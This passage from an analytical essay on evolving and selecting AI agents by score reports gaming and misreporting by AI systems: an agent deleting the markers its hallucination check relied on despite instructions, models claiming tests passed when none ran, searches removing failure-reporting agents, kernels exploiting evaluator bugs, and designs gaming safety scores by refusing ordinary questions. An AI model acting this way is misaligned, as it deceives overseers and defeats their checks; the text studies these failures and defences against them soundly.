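A stronger theorem gives conditions under which total value eventually falls below any given level. Changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. In the table, no attribute can fall below zero, which limits the loss.

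Both results concern a single optimiser that gets as close as possible to the highest score. A population selected on noisy scores for a few dozen rounds may stop well short of that. Stopping short can be an advantage, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among works that discuss limiting optimisation as a safeguard. Both results also assume that the attributes compete with one another. Security fits this assumption because time spent on it is taken from reports, but a trait that uses no time or other resources may survive without being scored. The correlated response predicts how far an unscored trait will move in the next round, whereas the theorem describes where it ends up if nobody intervenes.

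Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the score during optimization can help. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value it adds per unit of resource. At the start of the example, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity 0.07, so a score that counts only revenue and engagement works well at first. In the middle row, all four sensitivities are equal, and the designer should stop the optimization there.

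Choosing the most sensitive attributes at each revision guarantees improvement if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between revisions. A company could also revise its weights between rounds, but it would need to know the current value of attributes it may have left out because they were hard to measure.

### Why spread matters as well as weight

A component affects the ranking only if agents differ on it. Suppose a company gives equal weight to tests passed and volume of output. Across the agents, tests have a standard deviation of 3 points and volume has one of 20, and the two are unrelated. The correlation between a component and the total score is:

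r = wσ / √(sum of all w²σ²)

Here w is the component's weight and σ its standard deviation. With equal weights, the correlation with the composite score is 3/√(3² + 20²) = 0.15 for tests and 0.99 for volume. If the company keeps the top quarter, the new parents average 25 points above the old mean on volume but only about half a point above it on tests, so the company has in effect ranked its agents by volume. Even with a weight of 0.9 on tests and 0.1 on volume, the correlation is only 0.80 for tests and still 0.60 for volume.

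The choice of units has the same effect. The support company subtracts computing bills in dollars, so the difference between a $3 bill and a $5 bill is only two points. If it recorded the bills in cents, the difference would be 200 points and cost would decide the ranking.

The spread of agents' scores on each component also changes as selection proceeds. Once nearly all the agents pass the same tests, test results no longer separate them. The judge's rating may then determine which agents the company copies, even though nobody has changed the formula.

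### A fitness rule for trading agents

Some designers multiply components instead of adding them. MQL5's *Эволюционный отбор LLM-агентов в MetaTrader 5* ("Evolutionary selection of LLM agents in MetaTrader 5") is a Russian-language tutorial for users of a trading platform. Its 20 agents all use xAI's model Grok but have instructions for different trading styles. After every 20 trades across the population, the system deletes the bottom quarter and makes altered copies of the top quarter. The rule is:

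fitness = Sharpe ratio × √N

An agent's fitness is its Sharpe ratio multiplied by √N, where N is the number of trades it has made. The Sharpe ratio is the agent's average profit per trade divided by the standard deviation of those profits, so steady gains produce a high ratio. An agent with a ratio of 1.0 over 4 trades has a fitness of 1.0 × √4 = 2, the same as an agent with a ratio of 0.2 over 100 trades (0.2 × √100 = 2).

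Agents with fewer than three trades are not ranked, a rule meant to guard against luck. The tutorial points out that an agent with three profitable trades out of three looks better than one with 50 out of 70, although the second record is more reliable. The minimum is low, and the first round of selection comes early, when the population has made 20 trades and at most six agents can have made three.

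The formula is the t-statistic, which measures how clearly an average differs from zero. Fitness therefore reflects how confident we can be that an agent makes a profit, not how large that profit is. An agent that averages 1 point a trade with a standard deviation of 5 has the same fitness as one that averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 50, if both have made the same number of trades.

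The formula also leaves out losses that haven't happened yet. Suppose an agent loses 150 points in one trade out of 100 and gains either 0.5 or 1.5 points, equally often, in the rest. In the long run, it loses about half a point a trade. But its first 20 trades have an 82% chance of including no large loss, and its fitness would then be about 2 × √20 = 8.9, more than four times that of the agent with 100 modestly profitable trades.

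An agent's trade count also depends partly on how often the system draws it. The system draws an agent to analyse each new price, and among agents with enough trades, fitter ones are more likely to be drawn. If an agent's ratio stays positive and steady, being drawn more often raises its fitness further. The tutorial limits this advantage by reserving a 30% chance for agents with too few trades to judge.

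The formula does not measure how the agents' trades relate to each other. If the five best agents all follow market momentum, their altered copies probably will too, and a sudden reversal could hurt much of the population at once.

### Scoring individuals or groups

An agent that performs well alone can perform badly in a group. Takata, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents*, studied this with small simulated agents that move towards a chemical and run on simple neural networks, not language models. An earlier version, Takata, Maruyama and colleagues' *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization* (2024), gives the details.

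The researchers evolved the networks for 2,000 generations, testing each one alone in a field with five patches of the chemical. Every ten generations, they placed 1,024 copies of the best network in one field, where each copy left its own chemical trail. They measured how much the copies collected on average, but did not use this group score for selection.

In the run presented in detail, the individual score levelled off and stayed high. The group score peaked around generation 500, when most agents sat still in clusters, and then fell to roughly its level at generation 100. Across ten runs, networks with similarly high individual scores had very different group scores.

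Takata and colleagues attribute the decline to a weaker link between what the agents sense and how they move, and conclude that individual incentives worked against the collective interest. The figures in the earlier version fit that explanation poorly. The link was weakest around generation 500, when the group did best. In the later generations of the ten runs, the group usually scored higher when the link was weaker (average correlation −0.41).

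The earlier version also suggests that the networks may have drifted. Many networks perform equally well alone, and selection on individual scores can't distinguish those that also work well in a crowd. This explanation seems more plausible, and it would mean that selection neglected group performance rather than actively reducing it.

Selecting agents on individual scores can do harm when agents gain at each other's expense. Hens in shared cages injure and kill one another by pecking. Muir's *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996) describes keeping or rejecting whole cages, each housing the offspring of one father. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth.

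The control in that experiment was an unselected line in single cages, so these figures don't compare group selection with individual selection. For that comparison, *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports related work in which survival got worse when breeders selected individual hens from the same base population.

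Breeders can also combine individual and group scores:

criterion = own score + g × sum of the group-mates' scores

The weight g sets how much an agent's composite score depends on its group's total rather than its own score, from 0 (own score only) to 1 (group total only). Suppose agent X scores 80 and its two teammates score 40 each, while agent Y scores 65 and its two teammates score 60 each. X has the higher individual score, but Y has the higher composite score once g exceeds 0.375.

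How designers form the groups matters too. Muir and colleagues bred two lines of quail for weight, one kept in family groups and the other in random groups, and estimated each bird's breeding value the same way in both. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per selection cycle in the family groups and by 0.13 grams in the random groups. In a family group, aggressive birds harm relatives that share their genes, so aggressive families do worse. A designer could get a similar effect by testing each agent in a team of its own copies, where a design that undermines its teammates lowers its own score.

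Scoring agents by group has drawbacks. Twenty agents in teams of five produce only four team scores per round, so luck matters more. In mixed teams, a poor agent can gain copies because its teammates did well. Keeping only the best team would discard three-quarters of the designs at once. Muir and colleagues warn of a similar loss of diversity when breeders select whole families. Testing each design in a team of its own copies avoids free riding between designs, but it doesn't show how a design will behave alongside others.

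A group can also raise its score by changing its membership. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), from the AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS) project at Berkeley, used an evolutionary tool to rewrite the code of a team of software-writing agents. A language model labelled failures in the logs, such as repeated steps or premature claims of success, and these labels guided the search. Over 46 iterations, the team's score rose from 0.136 to 0.50, and failures fell from about seven per run to about one.

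Cemri and colleagues also found that, without strict guardrails, the search improved the score by deleting the agents that reported failures. A failure count can fall because less goes wrong or because fewer problems are reported. If a reviewer reports four of seven problems, removing the reviewer could cut the count to three without fixing anything. The guardrail they mention is a mandatory "evidence gate", presumably a rule that the team must supply proof before its work counts. If the count of one failure per run comes from the same labelling that guided the search, it needs an independent check before anyone treats it as evidence of better software.

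### Caps, ranks and gates

Designers can change the formula itself. The table shows three common changes applied to the coding company's score. The row on ranks is based on the assumption that an hour of fixes moves an agent up six places on tests, while an hour of report writing moves it up three places on volume and four on rating.

| Formula | Hour of hard fixes | Hour of report writing | Hour of security work |
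|---|---|---|---|
| Original weighted sum | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Caps on volume and rating, after the agent reaches them | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranks instead of points | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Security gate, before the agent passes it | 0 | 0 | May lead to a pass, which makes the score count |
| Security gate, after the agent passes it | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

With a cap, a measurement stops adding to the score above a set level. Once an agent has reached the caps on volume and rating, another report adds nothing, and hard fixes raise its score most. Caps also limit what an agent can gain from a scoring bug worth hundreds of points. But the designer must know how much volume is enough, and agents will spend the time saved on reports on whichever work now adds most to their score, which is still not security work.

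Rank normalisation replaces each measurement with the agent's position in the population. This removes differences in units and spread, because every component runs from first place to last. But it exaggerates trivial differences. If all 20 agents pass between 98% and 100% of tests, one lucky result can move an agent up several places. Ranks also hide a general decline, because they stay the same if every agent gets worse by the same amount.

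Under a gate, an agent's score counts only if the agent passes a check. In a weighted sum, an agent can make up for poor security with extra reports, but it can't if security is a gate. Gates therefore suit requirements that nothing else should outweigh. If no agent passes, though, selection can't distinguish between them by score. Once an agent passes, more security work doesn't raise its score, so agents tend to end up just above the threshold.

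Insecure agents can also pass a gate by luck. If each of 20 insecure agents has a 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. The company can reduce this problem by testing each copy instead of letting it inherit its parent's pass. Retesting won't help if agents have learned to satisfy the check without being secure.

### Keeping objectives apart

A designer can also avoid combining the measurements. Pareto selection removes an agent only if some rival does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. It needs no weights, and changing the units has no effect. It can preserve compromises that a weighted sum would reject. Suppose three agents score (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45) on two objectives. Whatever the weights, one of the first two has the highest weighted sum, but Pareto selection keeps all three.

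In AgentBreeder, Rosser and Foerster select teams of agents this way, with capability and safety as the two objectives. They ran it for 20 generations with each of three capability benchmarks: DROP for reading, MMLU for general knowledge and GPQA for graduate-level science. A judge model graded the safety of the teams' responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The researchers also measured helpfulness, to detect designs that were safe only because they refused to answer.

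The paper reports an average safety improvement of 79.4% "while maintaining or improving capability scores", but the results of the separate runs are less even. The best scores among the starting designs were 40.8 for safety and 87.2 for helpfulness.

| Run | Safety of the chosen design | Gain over the safest starting design | Capability: best starting design, then chosen design | Helpfulness of the chosen design |
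|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 86.0 | 111% | 78.0, then 62.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 84.4 | 107% | 81.6, then 84.0 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 49.2 | 21% | 32.4, then 36.8 | 86.8 |

In the DROP run, the chosen design was less capable than six of the seven starting designs, so the claim about capability doesn't hold there. In the other two runs, the chosen design was more capable than the best starting design, but by less than the margins of error.

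The GPQA run also produced a design with a safety score of 95.2 but a helpfulness score of only 49.6, a drop of 43%. Rosser and Foerster describe such designs as gaming the safety test, for example by refusing any question outside their field. Pareto selection does not remove a design with the highest safety score, because no other design scores higher on safety. The researchers excluded such designs when they chose the best one. Otherwise, the safety gain in that run would have been 133% instead of 21%.

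A single design was chosen from each run by adding up the scores. Keeping objectives separate during the search therefore postpones the choice of weights until someone has to choose an agent.

Rosser and Foerster also ran a version that selected only on capability. Safety still improved modestly, even though it wasn't selected for. They conclude that two objectives produce more capable designs than one, but the evidence is mixed. On DROP, the best design scored 79.0 with two objectives and 72.3 with one, while on GPQA it scored 39.2 with two and 41.2 with one.

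Adding objectives reduces the chance that something important goes unmeasured, but it weakens selection. If 20 agents have unrelated scores on two objectives, Pareto selection keeps about four of them on average. With three objectives it keeps about seven, and with five it keeps about 14, including agents that are mediocre at nearly everything.

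## How agents earn points without doing the task

A formula for combining measurements relies on each measurement reflecting real work, but evaluators have faults. A test may accept a wrong answer, or a scoring program may award full marks when it crashes. An exploit is a specific way to earn points from an evaluator without doing the task.

### Why selection finds faults

A population of agents finds faults in its evaluator partly because it makes so many attempts. Suppose one altered copy in 1,000 happens to exploit a fault. A developer who tries 80 copies has an 8% chance of producing at least one such agent, and one who tries 2,000 has an 86% chance. The selection rule copies any agent with a high score, regardless of how it earned the points. An agent that does the task but scores lower is retired to make room.

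*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured how much more common this becomes with repeated optimisation. Coding agents built on three frontier models could see their results on a public set of evaluations, while the researchers rechecked the code on a held-out set. After 10 steps of optimisation, 26.4% of cases had improved on the public set but not on the held-out set. After 100 steps, 57.8% had. These figures probably overstate how common exploits are, because they also include code that merely overfits the public examples.

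The study also had agents criticise their own work, either at random times or after a suspicious jump in score. In some cases, this cut the rate by 17 to 19 points on tasks to speed up code for graphics processors. It had no consistent effect on a benchmark of algorithm problems, and in some settings it made matters worse.

### Cases from digital evolution

Researchers met this problem long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures. The accounts were chosen as the best of 90 submissions, so they show what can happen but not how often.

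Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored each creature by the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some of the new high scorers consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air, and scored almost ten times better than before without jumping.

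GenProg is a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. The researchers compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which they had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The scoring program gave full marks when it found no file, so every candidate in the population got a perfect score, and selection could no longer favor working repairs over broken ones.

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs,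 so they passed the test and still replicated quickly outside it.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

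Ofria's test removed only the replicators that looked fast, so fast replicators that looked slow during the test survived. Similarly, when engineers remove only the exploits they notice, the hidden ones stay in the population.

The collection includes several other types of fault:

| Fault in the evaluator | What scored well |
|---|---|
| The tests accept a trivial answer | A "repaired" sorting program that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted |
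| A limit measures the wrong thing | Programs that slept forever, which kept them within a cap on processor time |
| The test follows a pattern | Neural networks that ignored the objects they were meant to learn about, because food and poison always alternated |
| The simulator's arithmetic breaks down | An aircraft-landing system whose enormous braking force overflowed the calculation and counted as zero |
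| Competitors can crash | A tic-tac-toe player whose absurdly distant moves made its opponents run out of memory |

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Random mutation produced all those exploits. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, language models design each change, so an exploit there could be deliberate.

Zhang and colleagues started an archive of agents with a single coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, OpenAI's model o1 read the log of a task that a parent agent chosen from the archive had failed, and proposed one general improvement. The parent then added that improvement to a copy of its own code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2%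 to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

An agent's weight in the draw for parents is:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. Among agents with no children, one that solves 50% of the tasks gets a weight of 0.5 and one that solves 20% gets 0.047, so the weaker agent still has a small chance of being chosen.

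This formula limits the damage from an inflated score. An agent that reached 90% through exploits would have a weight of 0.98, only about twice that of an honest agent at 50%, and that weight would fall with each child it produced. The rule also excludes agents with a perfect score. When Zhang and colleagues instead always chose the best agent as the parent, the final score on SWE-bench was only 39.7%, so the formula's weaker preference for high scorers didn't reduce the system's performance.

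The agents could have cheated, because o1 saw the private tests for each failed task and might have passed on the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the first agent's rate. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent, so most of its gain looks genuine. The evidence is weaker for the agent evolved on Polyglot, whose advantage shrank to just over one percentage point when the researchers replaced its model with either of two Claude models.

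The exploit appeared in a separate run of 150 rounds, meant to fix a fault in the model behind the agents. When the model had a very long history to read, it sometimes made up tool use, writing that it had run the tests and they had all passed when it had not run anything.

To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers in the log whenever it used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent worked on three tasks and could score up to 2 on each. Agents earned the first point for avoiding invented tool use and the second for using tools in every call to the model.

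One agent reached an average score of 1.67 honestly, partly by deleting invented results from its output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The check could then detect nothing, whether or not the model was still inventing results. The ADRS search had a similar effect when it deleted the agents that reported failures.

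This exploit may not have been deliberate. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and a comment in the altered code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format instead of text markers". A programmer might make the same change to tidy up. Selection would reward the change whether or not it was deliberate. But knowledge of the check does seem to matter, since the researchers found such exploits more often when they left the checking code visible.

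### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

A company can also publish an exploit as a success. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the company claimed speeds up to 10 to 100 times those of PyTorch, a standard software library. A Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they did not perform as claimed.

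Sakana admitted in a correction that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which had let some kernels avoid the correctness check (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). On its page for the revised project, Sakana now writes that existing kernel benchmarks have exploitable loopholes and presents a stricter one. The accompanying paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that pass the checks of KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

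Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes common exploits. Some programs call an existing library instead of containing a new kernel. Others contain a kernel but never run it. A third kind does no work and passes because the correct answer from an earlier run is still in memory. It looks extremely fast, so a search for speed will favour it over any kernel that does the calculation.

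Sakana's correction did not fix the kernels already published. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own results with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel marked correct. If it gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

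Later developers have added defences against these exploits. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a system that isolates the reference answer in memory and inspects each program's code before running it. The system also tells its agents not to cheat, but its developers do not count this as enforcement.

### What happens after a loophole is closed

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) compares several ways of searching for loopholes in regulations. Like a score, a regulation rewards or penalises measurable things and only partly captures what its drafters wanted. The researchers took 32 real regulations that authorities had later amended to close loopholes, and removed the amendments. Without mentioning loopholes, they then asked a language model for strategies that would score well under the old rules. A second model simulated the results.

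Each method could generate the same number of strategies. In best-of-N, the model writes them all at once without feedback. In evolutionary prompt search, a language model combines and mutates earlier strategies. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. Iterative prompting only shows the model a growing list of patches, which are rules that close the loopholes it has already found. Recall is the percentage of known loopholes that a method found. The tests also included 20 invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the same 20 rewritten for fictional worlds.

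| Method | Recall, historical | Recall, invented | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Evolutionary search did no better than best-of-N on the historical regulations, which suggests that most of the success there came from the number of attempts. A judge model also rated evolution's strategies the least feasible on that set. Evolution clearly beat best-of-N only on the invented regulations. Reinforcement learning led only on the historical set. The models may have encountered some of those loopholes in training, since the researchers reconstructed them from news reports, forums and policy documents.

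During reinforcement learning, Liu, Mou and colleagues turned each successful loophole into a patch and added it to the rules for the next round. For five regulations, they extended this process from 10 rounds to 100. Scores peaked early for most of the five, but the model kept finding loopholes to the end. Many later strategies used the same underlying trick, reworded to comply with the patches. The researchers explain that many patches addressed the visible way of earning points but not the mechanism behind it.

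Multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 made the model take longer to find its first loophole but had little effect on how many it eventually found. This test used only reinforcement learning, so evolutionary search may respond differently. In a separate test, strategies from different methods faced the same growing set of patches, and those from evolutionary search failed sooner than those from reinforcement learning.

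### When one inflated score takes over

In a population of agents copied by score, an agent that cheats on a test gives the developer a bad result and can also become the parent of the next generation. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) warn in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that one exploit with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search meaningless.

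An exploit could spread quickly in Vesper, a system that evolves programs in five separate groups called islands, each with at most five programs. In 70% of draws, the parent comes from the top 20% of the island by score, which in an island of five is a single program. If that program uses an exploit, it becomes the parent of at least 70% of the island's new candidates, which may inherit the exploit and displace programs that do the task. Vesper also copies top programs to neighbouring islands at intervals, which can spread the exploit further.

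The researchers tested Vesper on fitting 26 circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sums are about 2.636. Without any protection, runs with the stronger of two OpenAI models recorded scores above 10 billion.

Vesper counters such exploits with a second agent that reads the code of each scored candidate and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. It bars flagged candidates from becoming parents. With the weaker model, the reviewer flagged no candidates. With the stronger model, it flagged 7.8%, rising to 16.6% when agents could consult the record of earlier attempts, perhaps because they picked up exploits from it.

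Ishibashi and colleagues' results don't support their claim that this review improved the search with the stronger model. The table gives the best total from two runs of each version. For the runs without review, the researchers discarded every score above 3 as impossible.

| Model and access to earlier attempts | Best total with review | Best total without review |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, no access | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
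| Stronger model, access | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| Weaker model, no access | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| Weaker model, access | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Review never raised the best total. Part of the reason may be that review used up tokens, and every version had the same token limit. With the stronger model, reviewed runs produced about a quarter fewer candidates. The best total is also a poor measure of the damage, since a run can find one excellent legitimate program even if most of its effort goes into descendants of an exploit. A score of 10 billion is easy to reject here because the circles have to fit in the square, but many tasks have no such obvious limit.

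The researchers did not measure how often the reviewer was wrong. A single missed exploit may be enough to take over an island. Suppose 26 exploits appear in a run, the average number flagged with the stronger model and no access to earlier attempts. If the reviewer missed 10% of them, there would be a 94% chance that at least one got through. At a miss rate of 1%, the chance would still be 23%. As in Ofria's experiment, the exploits that survive would be the ones the reviewer can't recognise, and their descendants would probably be hard to recognise too.

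If the reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of 300 honest candidates, it would bar 15 of them, and unusual solutions are probably the most likely to look suspicious. The reviewer also ran on the weaker of the two models, and it flagged nothing when it reviewed that same model's work. However, the unprotected runs with that model contained no impossible scores, which suggests that the model produced few exploits or none, rather than that the reviewer missed them.

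### Selecting on results the agents cannot see

Another defence is to score agents on data they cannot access. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of Google's evolutionary coding system AlphaEvolve, warns that the search may exploit the evaluator. It recommends fixing random seeds, which makes scores repeatable, and checking the winners on held-out data after the experiment. Fixed seeds have a drawback, since Ofria's organisms exploited unchanging test inputs. A check at the end can reject a bad winner, but by then the search may have spent many rounds choosing parents that scored well through exploits.

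*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a research agent's code and uses held-out data throughout the search for better versions. After each rewrite, the agent works on a set of tasks and sees only public scores. The system grades the agent's solutions on private data and keeps the rewrite only if this grade improves. A solution that exploits the public score is unlikely to do well on the private data, so exploiting it gives the agent no advantage in selection.

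In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The researchers then tested the agents on kernel tasks that were not used in selection. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32%, below the 39% of an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. Selection can therefore reduce exploits even when nobody scores them directly, though the evidence comes from only one run.

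Hidden scoring works only if the agents can't alter what the evaluator reads. The Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination check was hidden, but it relied on a log written by the agents' own code. One agent defeated the check by changing that code.

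## When agents produce work about the score instead of the product

Agents can produce score-directed work, which replaces the product with output about the score, the ranking or their own merit. The invented support company would have this problem if its agents stopped answering customers and instead wrote essays on the quality of their answers.

An agent may describe or grade its own work (self-assessment), track the ranking, build tools used only to evaluate itself, or study the evaluator to learn what earns points. All of these can be useful in moderation, as when a programmer tests her own code, but they become a problem when they displace work on the product.

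When work about the score raises the score, it is a form of proxy gaming, and selection will spread it. Otherwise it only wastes time, and selection should gradually remove it.

### AgentBazaar

AgentBazaar, the platform of 104 agents, appears to have rewarded work directed at the score. Sunjun, the operator, gave each agent a specialty. Some were practical, such as security monitoring, while others had names like "qualia transcription". In every cycle, the agents posted work to a shared board, and the judge model, a version of Google's Gemma, graded it from 0 to 2. The grades affected each agent's reputation, which in turn affected its right to teach and its risk of exile.

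Sunjun's *We Built a Live AI Society Where Agents Trade, Evolve and Compete* describes a smaller version with eight agents and harsher economics. A piece of work earned between 0.2 and 1 credit depending on its quality grade, and reading another agent's work cost 2 credits, so even a top-graded agent had to produce two pieces to read one. The platform expelled agents that fell below a threshold and replaced the weakest every 50 cycles. Sunjun wrote that agents producing poor work could not sustain themselves, but this is true only if the grades reflect quality.

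In the larger version, Sunjun noticed posts on the board that sounded profound but meant nothing. A post claiming "stabilization of the recursive sentiment manifold" scored higher than one that reported fixing a bug in how an agent classified sarcasm. Agents that wrote the first kind of post gained reputation and taught their style to the rest. Agents also began mass-producing tools that only evaluated the agents themselves.

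Half of all the work was about the agents themselves, because Sunjun's own schedule assigned it. He later cut that share to 5%.

| Type of work | Original schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Self-diagnosis and self-improvement | 50% | 5% |
| Building on other agents' work | 15% | 20% |
| Topics from a pool | 10% | 15% |
| The agent's own goals | 10% | 0% |
| Other agents' goals | 10% | 10% |
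| Random topics from a language model | 5% | 5% |
| News and other outside data | 0% | 30% |
| Building chains of tools | 0% | 15% |

Sunjun rejected five other remedies before settling on this change and a new prompt for the judge. He decided against requiring logs of tool use instead of free text because the agents couldn't call tools during their self-improvement cycles, and text is what they produce for one another anyway. He expected that scoring agents by their number of tool calls would lead to pointless calls. Scoring them by how often other agents used their work seemed unsuitable because the specialties were too far apart for most agents to need one another's output.

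The problem with periodic tests was who would write them. Agents would write easy ones for themselves, Sunjun couldn't write them for 104 specialties, some of which he didn't fully understand, and having Anthropic's model Claude write them would cost too much. The fifth idea was to have Claude grade the work. With 500 cycles a day, that meant 52,000 grades a day, at an estimated daily cost of $150 to $250. Sunjun doesn't discuss having Claude grade a random sample, but at the same price per grade, grading 5% of the work would have cost about $8 to $13 a day.

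His list of five remedies doesn't establish his conclusion that any single metric gets gamed. He calls the remedies attempts but gives no results for any of them. He objects to tool logs, usage scores and a stronger judge because of feasibility and cost. He objects to the other two, counting tool calls and letting agents write their own tests, because he predicts that agents would game them.

### A judge that looks for emptiness

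Sunjun's new prompt gave the judge ways to recognise empty work instead of a description of good work. Its central test was "If you remove all adjectives and abstract nouns, what concrete information remains?" An entry automatically scored 0 if it claimed an improvement without a before-and-after comparison, used impressive terms without showing any work, or contained no data, inputs, outputs or error messages. The prompt also listed suspicious phrases, such as "harmonization of", and told the judge to choose 0 when in doubt between 0 and 1.

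Almost everything then scored 0. Sunjun took this as a sign that the work had lacked substance, but such a strict prompt might fail good work too. His description of the sarcasm bug fix includes no test results or sample output, so the fix might also have scored 0. If nearly every agent scores 0, the grades also provide little basis for choosing which agents to copy or retire.

A judge that only reads the text can't tell whether its details are real, so an agent could satisfy the new prompt by inventing a before-and-after comparison. Agents can also reword banned phrases, much as strategies in the study of regulatory loopholes were reworded to comply with new patches. Sunjun expects something like this and plans to keep adjusting the prompt.

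He hoped the rest of the system would correct itself once the grades were accurate. Agents that posted empty work would lose reputation, then the right to teach, and eventually their place on the platform. He reports promising "early signs" but no later measurements.

The evidence is weak. It is one operator's account of his own platform, with no control group and no figures for the quality of the work before or after the changes. He changed the judge's prompt and the schedule together, so readers could not tell which one had caused any improvement. His two contrasting entries also seem to be typical examples rather than graded submissions from the records.

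If the same schedule applied to all agents, they were all told to do the same amount of work about themselves, so selection had no differences to act on and couldn't have produced the 50% share either. Selection could still have changed how they wrote about themselves and which tools they built when told to improve, which could explain the spread of grand, empty prose.

Sunjun also writes that when he directly questioned the agents with strange specialties, their answers were better than a human's, though he had said he didn't fully understand some of these fields. Either the agents could do good work that the judge had not encouraged, or he rated their answers highly because of the prose, as Gemma had.

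### Rappterbook's missing file

Agents can also produce talk instead of the product when they aren't clearly being selected by score. *Field Notes from the AI Frontier* describes a case on Rappterbook, a social network for AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its operator assigned 99 agents to write one Python file that would connect eight existing modules of a simulated Mars colony. Their instructions were to post code instead of conversation, in a specified format.

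Agents on Rappterbook started 134 discussions, one of which drew 84 comments, but a script that collects finished code from the discussions found no finished code. The operator called this "theater". The agents vote on one another's posts, but the account mentions no rule that copies or retires agents based on those votes.

The agents mostly argued about the design of the software, such as whether the simulation should run as a single thread, rather than about their own merit or ranking. The problem is still similar to score-directed work, because the agents discussed the product instead of producing it.

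The count of zero was also misleading, because five agents had posted working Python but labelled it only with the language, omitting the file name that the collecting script needed. A selection rule based on collected files would have ranked those five no higher than the agents that had only talked.

Other measurements on the site were faulty too. Its statistics had recorded only 520 of 2,401 comments. A program that checked for agreement among the agents marked a new task as settled before anyone had discussed it, because it was counting signs of agreement from the previous task.

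A sequel with the same main title, *Field Notes from the AI Frontier* (March 2026), reports much better results. The operator added a new preamble to the instructions and asked for a script that ranks agents by karma, the site's measure of reputation. Within 45 minutes, seven agents had posted versions of 33 to 105 lines. Others checked the data format and found time zone errors. The ranking script was the product here, so work on a ranking isn't always aimed at the score. Meanwhile, 14 versions of another Mars module had appeared in the discussions without the operator noticing.

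The operator credits the preamble, saying the agents produced 134 discussions and no code without it, then seven scripts in 45 minutes with it. But the first attempt also produced five working scripts, and the second task was easier because a stand-alone script doesn't have to fit eight existing modules. The operator later had the agents save files directly in the project folder, so a wrong label could no longer hide finished code. The discussions could then be used for reviews and bug reports.

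### Keeping score in the AI Village

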